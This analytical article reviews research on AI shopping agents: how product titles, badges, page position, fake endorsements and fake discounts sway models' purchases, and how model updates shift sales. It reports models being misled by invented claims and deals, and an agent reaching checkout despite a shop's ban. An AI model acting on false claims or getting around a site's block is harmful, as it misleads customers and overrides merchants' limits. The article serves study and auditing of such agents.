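The shop decides which products get an "Overall Pick" badge, but sellers can add praise to their own listings. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Filandrianos and colleagues, who compared price promotions, scarcity claims and endorsements by authorities. Endorsements changed AI recommendations the most, which fits the ACES finding that "Overall Pick" has far more influence than a scarcity label.

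*Incumbent Advantage* also tested invented endorsements, such as made-up clinical evidence. These reliably led models to prefer a challenger over an established brand in head-to-head comparisons, and were worth about 0.17 rating points. The "Overall Pick" badge in ACES was worth between 0.10 and 0.35 stars, so a false claim can apparently help a product about as much as the shop's own endorsement, although the models and tasks differ.

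Invented discounts can also work. Slobodan Manic (2026), in *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, ran 6,156 Christmas shopping trials with nine models. Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, and the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average, assuming every model had the same number of runs. This practitioner's test, published in the trade outlet Search Engine Journal, carries less weight than the controlled experiments, but it covers a tactic that the ACES researchers left out. They varied prices at random but never presented a price as a special offer.

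## Reworded titles, market shares and who can steer the agents

A seller can also influence an agent's choice without making a false claim. In another ACES experiment, Allouah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a "seller agent", which rewrote the title of one seller's product so that shopping agents would choose it more often.

For each category, a shopping agent first made 200 choices among the same eight products. Only the products' positions on the page changed between runs. The researchers then picked one product at random from those the agent had bought at least once. They gave the seller agent a screenshot of the page, the product's features as listed on Amazon and the sales of the competing products, and asked it for a better title. They told it not to make up features or use irrelevant keywords. The shopping agent then chose again from the same 200 arrangements, with only the title changed.

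The table shows the change in the product's selection rate, in percentage points. The last column follows from the other two if every category counts equally in the average.

| Shopping agent | Average change | Statistically significant changes | Average in the other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | toilet paper +15.4, phone cover +9.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 | mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 | +1.2 |
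| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 | phone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 | +1.0 |

The new title changed market share significantly in six of the 24 combinations of category and model. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result, so most of the six are probably real. These six account for nearly all of the average gains, which means a typical seller got little from the new title while a few got a lot.

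Smaller effects may have gone unnoticed. With 200 runs before and 200 after, a product that starts with a 20% selection rate has to gain or lose roughly 8 percentage points before the change is clearly distinguishable from chance. Claude's average is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.2 points.

### The Aothia mousepad

GPT-4.1's gain of 21.8 points was for a black desk mat from the brand Aothia. The old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector, Mouse Pad, Office Desk Mat" and then named the product in three more ways, with "Waterproof" near the end. The seller agent noted that the best-selling rivals put the main use first, immediately followed by the key features. Its new title began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad" and ended with the measurements, place of use and colour.

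The old title already contained nearly all of this information. The one new word was "Large", which the seller agent had first suggested with the condition "if true". The extra sales came from rivals such as Amazon Basics, MROCO and SteelSeries, whose listings had not changed.

The new title had much less effect on the other two shopping agents. The mat gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini gain could be chance. The researchers call Claude's gain significant but leave it out of the six results above. The title may have worked better on GPT-4.1 because the seller agent had studied that model's purchases when it wrote the title, or because buyer and seller were the same model and may favor similar titles. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

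MediaCat's headline, *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds*, overstates the evidence. Nobody wrote a competing title by hand, so the gain may be due to a clearer title, whoever wrote it.

Only one seller per page rewrote its title, and only once. The gains might cancel out if rivals also rewrote their titles, or grow if a seller kept testing new versions. The researchers did not test false claims. They also chose the product only from those with at least one sale, so the results don't show whether a new title can help a product that agents never buy.

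### Bestsellers and products that never sell

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran each model 1,000 times per category under the default prompt, again changing only the products' positions on the page. They call the fraction of runs in which an agent picks a product that product's market share, meaning the share the product would have if that agent did all the buying.

When choosing a fitness watch, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the same Fitbit 45% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it about 25% of the time. If all eight products were equally attractive, each would be picked 12.5% of the time. The agents never chose some of the stapler brands. The products' positions on the page were shuffled, so position cannot explain these differences.

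Allouah and colleagues warn that demand could concentrate on a few sellers. But human shoppers also favor popular brands, and the experiment does not show that agents would concentrate demand more than people do. The default prompt also exaggerates the risk because it describes the same typical person a thousand times, while a thousand real customers would differ in budget and taste.

### An update that changed the bestsellers

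The researchers started with Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview. While they were writing the paper, Google replaced it with the final Gemini 2.5 Flash and began to retire the preview. The researchers reran part of the study with the final version, using the same products.

The bestselling office lamp changed from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY, and the bestselling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit Versa lost 25.1 percentage points of market share, a Kenmore washing machine 25.6 and an MROCO mousepad 16.5. None of these sellers had done anything to cause the changes.

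The update also changed which places on the page were most valuable. The weight on the top row went from −0.071 to 0.586. The preview therefore chose a product in the top row slightly less often than the same product directly below it (exp(−0.071) = 0.93), whereas the final version chose it 80% more often (exp(0.586) = 1.80). Both versions favored the third column, but the most frequently chosen place moved from the bottom row to the top. With eight identical products, the fitted weights imply that the third place in the bottom row would be chosen 16.5% of the time before the update and 11.8% after it, while the share for the place above it would rise from 15.4% to 21.3%.

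These weights come from runs in which only position varied, which is why 0.586 differs from the 0.344 of the main August experiment. The weight rose from 0.586 to 0.659 in September, although the model's name stayed the same. A seller who watches only for new version numbers could therefore miss a change in demand, and so could a shop that had just redesigned its page.

### Two tests of whether agents agree

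If every agent had the same favourites, one product could dominate the market. Two tests from November 2026 seem to conflict on whether agents share favourites. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models chose among the same 20 Shopify products, 1,980 times in all, and never agreed on a favourite. *Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026) tested four commercial agents (Meta’s Muse, Grok Bot, Instinct and Dots) and reported that when one picked a product, at least one other did too in 73% of cases.

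The 73% overstates how closely the agents agreed, because each agent had to match only one of the other three. All four agreed on the top product in nearly a quarter of cases. If every agent named one product per request, these two figures imply that pairs of agents agreed, on average, between about 40% and 57% of the time. The average would be about 40% if the remaining matches were all between two agents, and about 57% if they were all among three.

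Manic's test is stricter, since it requires the models to have the same most frequent choice. Two models can fail it and still overlap a good deal. Suppose one picks product A in 40% of runs and B in 35%, and the other does the reverse. Their most frequent choices differ, but each model picks one of these two products in 75% of runs.

The Claude models were also all shown the same 20 products, while the agents in the other test had to find products themselves. Those agents' agreement may partly reflect similar search results. Muse, the only one of the four that fully shows its research, nearly always began with Meta's catalogue and took at most 50 options from it. When it also used a browser, it looked at three product pages on average. A product missing from that catalogue may never be among the options Muse chooses from, which is the stage ACES studies.

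Moore and Moore work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and ran the test with The Prompting Company, whose corporate clients include Nvidia and Google. Their article gives advice on selling to agents, and its evidence deserves less weight than a published experiment with a full method. But it does cover 11,307 runs of agents that people actually use, which ACES does not.

Their results also show that shared favourites can lose their lead when the customer asks for something specific. Between two hairdryers, the agents chose the cheaper Shark FlexStyle over the Dyson Airwrap in 91% of runs. When the customer had fine or colour-treated hair, they chose the Dyson in 51% of runs. For graphic design software in general, the agents named Canva in 78% of runs and Adobe in none, but they chose Adobe every time the customer needed professional-level results.

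### Who can steer the choice

The shop controls the badges and the order of the products, which were the strongest influences unrelated to the goods themselves in the 2025 experiments. Sellers control their titles and prices. They can pay for a better place, but the shop decides whether to sell it. The model's developer doesn't control any single listing, but a model update can shift a quarter of a category's sales overnight, probably without anyone at the company intending it.

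Customers can also steer the agents to some extent. In ACES, a sentence about price sensitivity outweighed most of the effect of position and badges. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges, and similarly found that agents treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule. When no preference was stated, nudges such as authority cues, social proof and scarcity consistently shifted the agents' choices, even between otherwise identical products. People were far less sensitive to these signals.

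Lower prices don't reliably win sellers an agent's recommendation. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026), agents in the Andreessen Horowitz test recommended the more trusted, more expensive seller over a cheap one in 72% of 275 comparisons. Discounts below 10% did not change their choice, and when discounts exceeded 50%, they avoided the cheaper seller. When two shops charged the same price, the agents chose the one with the better return policy in 86% of the tests. Avoiding steep discounts may protect customers from scams, but it may also make them miss clearance sales.

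That makes it important to distinguish honest rewording from deception. The Aothia title described the same mat more clearly, and a customer would have had no reason to complain. The fake Christmas deal in Manic's other test gave the customer a false reason to buy. A shop can check a false claim against the facts and remove it, and a better agent could do the same. It is much harder to object to a seller who moves "Non-Slip" to the front of a title.

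Honest rewording can still do harm if it moves sales away from a better product. ACES doesn't show whether this happened, because the mousepads had no correct ranking. If the old title obscured useful features, the new one may have led to better purchases. If the agent was only responding to word order, Aothia gained the 21.8 points for no good reason, and every rival would need a seller agent to win them back.

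Columbia Business School advises sellers to consider which agent they want to appeal to, as well as where the product appears. This is sensible for a large brand, but a small seller with one title for all customers has to hope that a version written for one model doesn't make the others less likely to choose the product. The seller will also have to check again after every model update.

### Who owns the agent, and where it may shop

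When a shop runs the agent, it controls the agent's standing instructions as well as the page. In flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, many models readily favoured a sponsor when instructed to. Amazon has its own assistant, Rufus, and Buy for Me, which buys from other merchants at the customer's request. Meta's Muse starts with Meta's catalogue. Both companies choose for customers while having an interest in what those customers see.

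An independent agent avoids that conflict only if shops let it in. *Who Gets Paid When AI Does the Shopping?* (Immerman and Rodriguez, 2026), another article from Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Amazon banned Muse in September 2026 while Shopify, which has no advertising business on Amazon's scale to protect, welcomed it. Amazon plausibly banned Muse to protect its advertising, since a shopper whose agent chooses a product elsewhere and only pays at Amazon never sees a sponsored listing. But Immerman and Rodriguez write as investors, and a shop may have other reasons to keep out software it does not control.

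The ban did not stop every agent. EconoTimes reports that in the Andreessen Horowitz checkout tests on Amazon, Grok Bot reached the cart in every run, while the other three agents were blocked every time. A customer's choice of agent can therefore determine which shops they can use. Even an agent that compares products carefully may find a worse offer than a careless one if it has no access to the largest shop.

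OpenAI has also made concessions to retailers. In March 2026 it moved away from the ChatGPT checkout it had announced six months earlier, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). It turned to retailers' own apps within ChatGPT and a connection to Shopify, which seem to leave retailers more control over their data.

Private companies are still setting the technical rules through competing standards, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe and the Universal Commerce Protocol from Google and Shopify, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026). Badges influenced the ACES agents more when supplied as data than when shown on a page, so the choice of fields in these protocols' data feeds could affect sales more than redesigning the shop.

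### Would a perfect agent solve the problem?

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model that assumes the AI agent always chooses well. The market has three products, of high, middle and low quality. A shop hosts two of them and earns a commission on their sales, and a rival sells the third elsewhere. The agent can reach all three, knows exactly how much each customer would pay for quality, and picks the best product for that customer regardless of position, badges or titles.

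The model shows that an agent's good choices don't guarantee a better outcome for customers, because sellers know how it chooses and set their prices accordingly. If the shop hosts the high- and middle-quality products, prices there can rise when customers let the agent decide. People comparing the two products themselves give too little weight to the difference in quality, which holds prices down, while the agent gives it full weight. Of the AI designs available to the shop, this pair of products with an agent that decides earns at least as much profit as any other. Yet both the shop's profit and the total benefit to customers can be lower than under the shop's best arrangement without AI.

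Guo and colleagues also consider an assistant that accurately picks out the two best products and leaves the final choice to the customer. Some people do worse than they would without AI, even though their best option is on the list and has become cheaper. Without AI, they would compare the premium product with a basic one. When the alternative is a middling product, the premium price stands out more, so they switch to it and lose more in quality than they save in money.

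In the model, handing over the whole decision removes that distortion. With real agents, it would replace the customer's distortions with the agent's own. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another experiment by Wadi and Ma, who tested eight language models in a simulated shop. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking up product details carried an artificial cost. A customer who types "get me some coffee" gives a similarly vague instruction.

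Such flaws would also change how sellers compete. When an agent responds only to price and quality, a seller has to offer a lower price or a better product. But Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured the top row, so a seller facing that agent might gain more by paying for a place there than by offering a discount. The price predictions of Guo and colleagues do not apply directly to such a market.

### Proposals for testing agents

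Allouah and colleagues call for continuous auditing, because a single test goes out of date with the next update. They also want developers or independent evaluators to publish a choice profile for each model, showing how strongly it responds to position, badges, price, ratings and reviews, much as existing leaderboards show how well models complete tasks. Developers would disclose updates likely to shift sales, and customers could compare agents before letting one spend their money.

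A drawback of publishing the profiles is that sellers could use them too. If a profile warned customers about a bias toward the top-left corner, sellers would also learn which place to buy. But large sellers can already run such tests themselves, so publication would mostly help those who can't. The profiles would also need to cover more than the default prompt, because one sentence about the customer changed the results so much.

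The researchers suggest that shops adapt their layouts and rankings to agents. They expect some of the usual ways of earning money from sellers to lose their effect, and propose that shops could instead improve titles and images for sellers. A shop that did so would control the wording as well as the order and the badges, and would have to decide which of two competing mousepads gets the better title.

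According to MediaCat, the researchers want regulators to protect consumers if shops do not build storefronts for agents and developers do not test their models openly. Guo and colleagues advise regulators to look at what customers end up buying, as well as whether the AI ranks products accurately, and to check whether the benefits last after sellers change their prices. An audit like ACES can help regulators examine purchases, but it cannot show how sellers would respond, because ACES sets prices at random.
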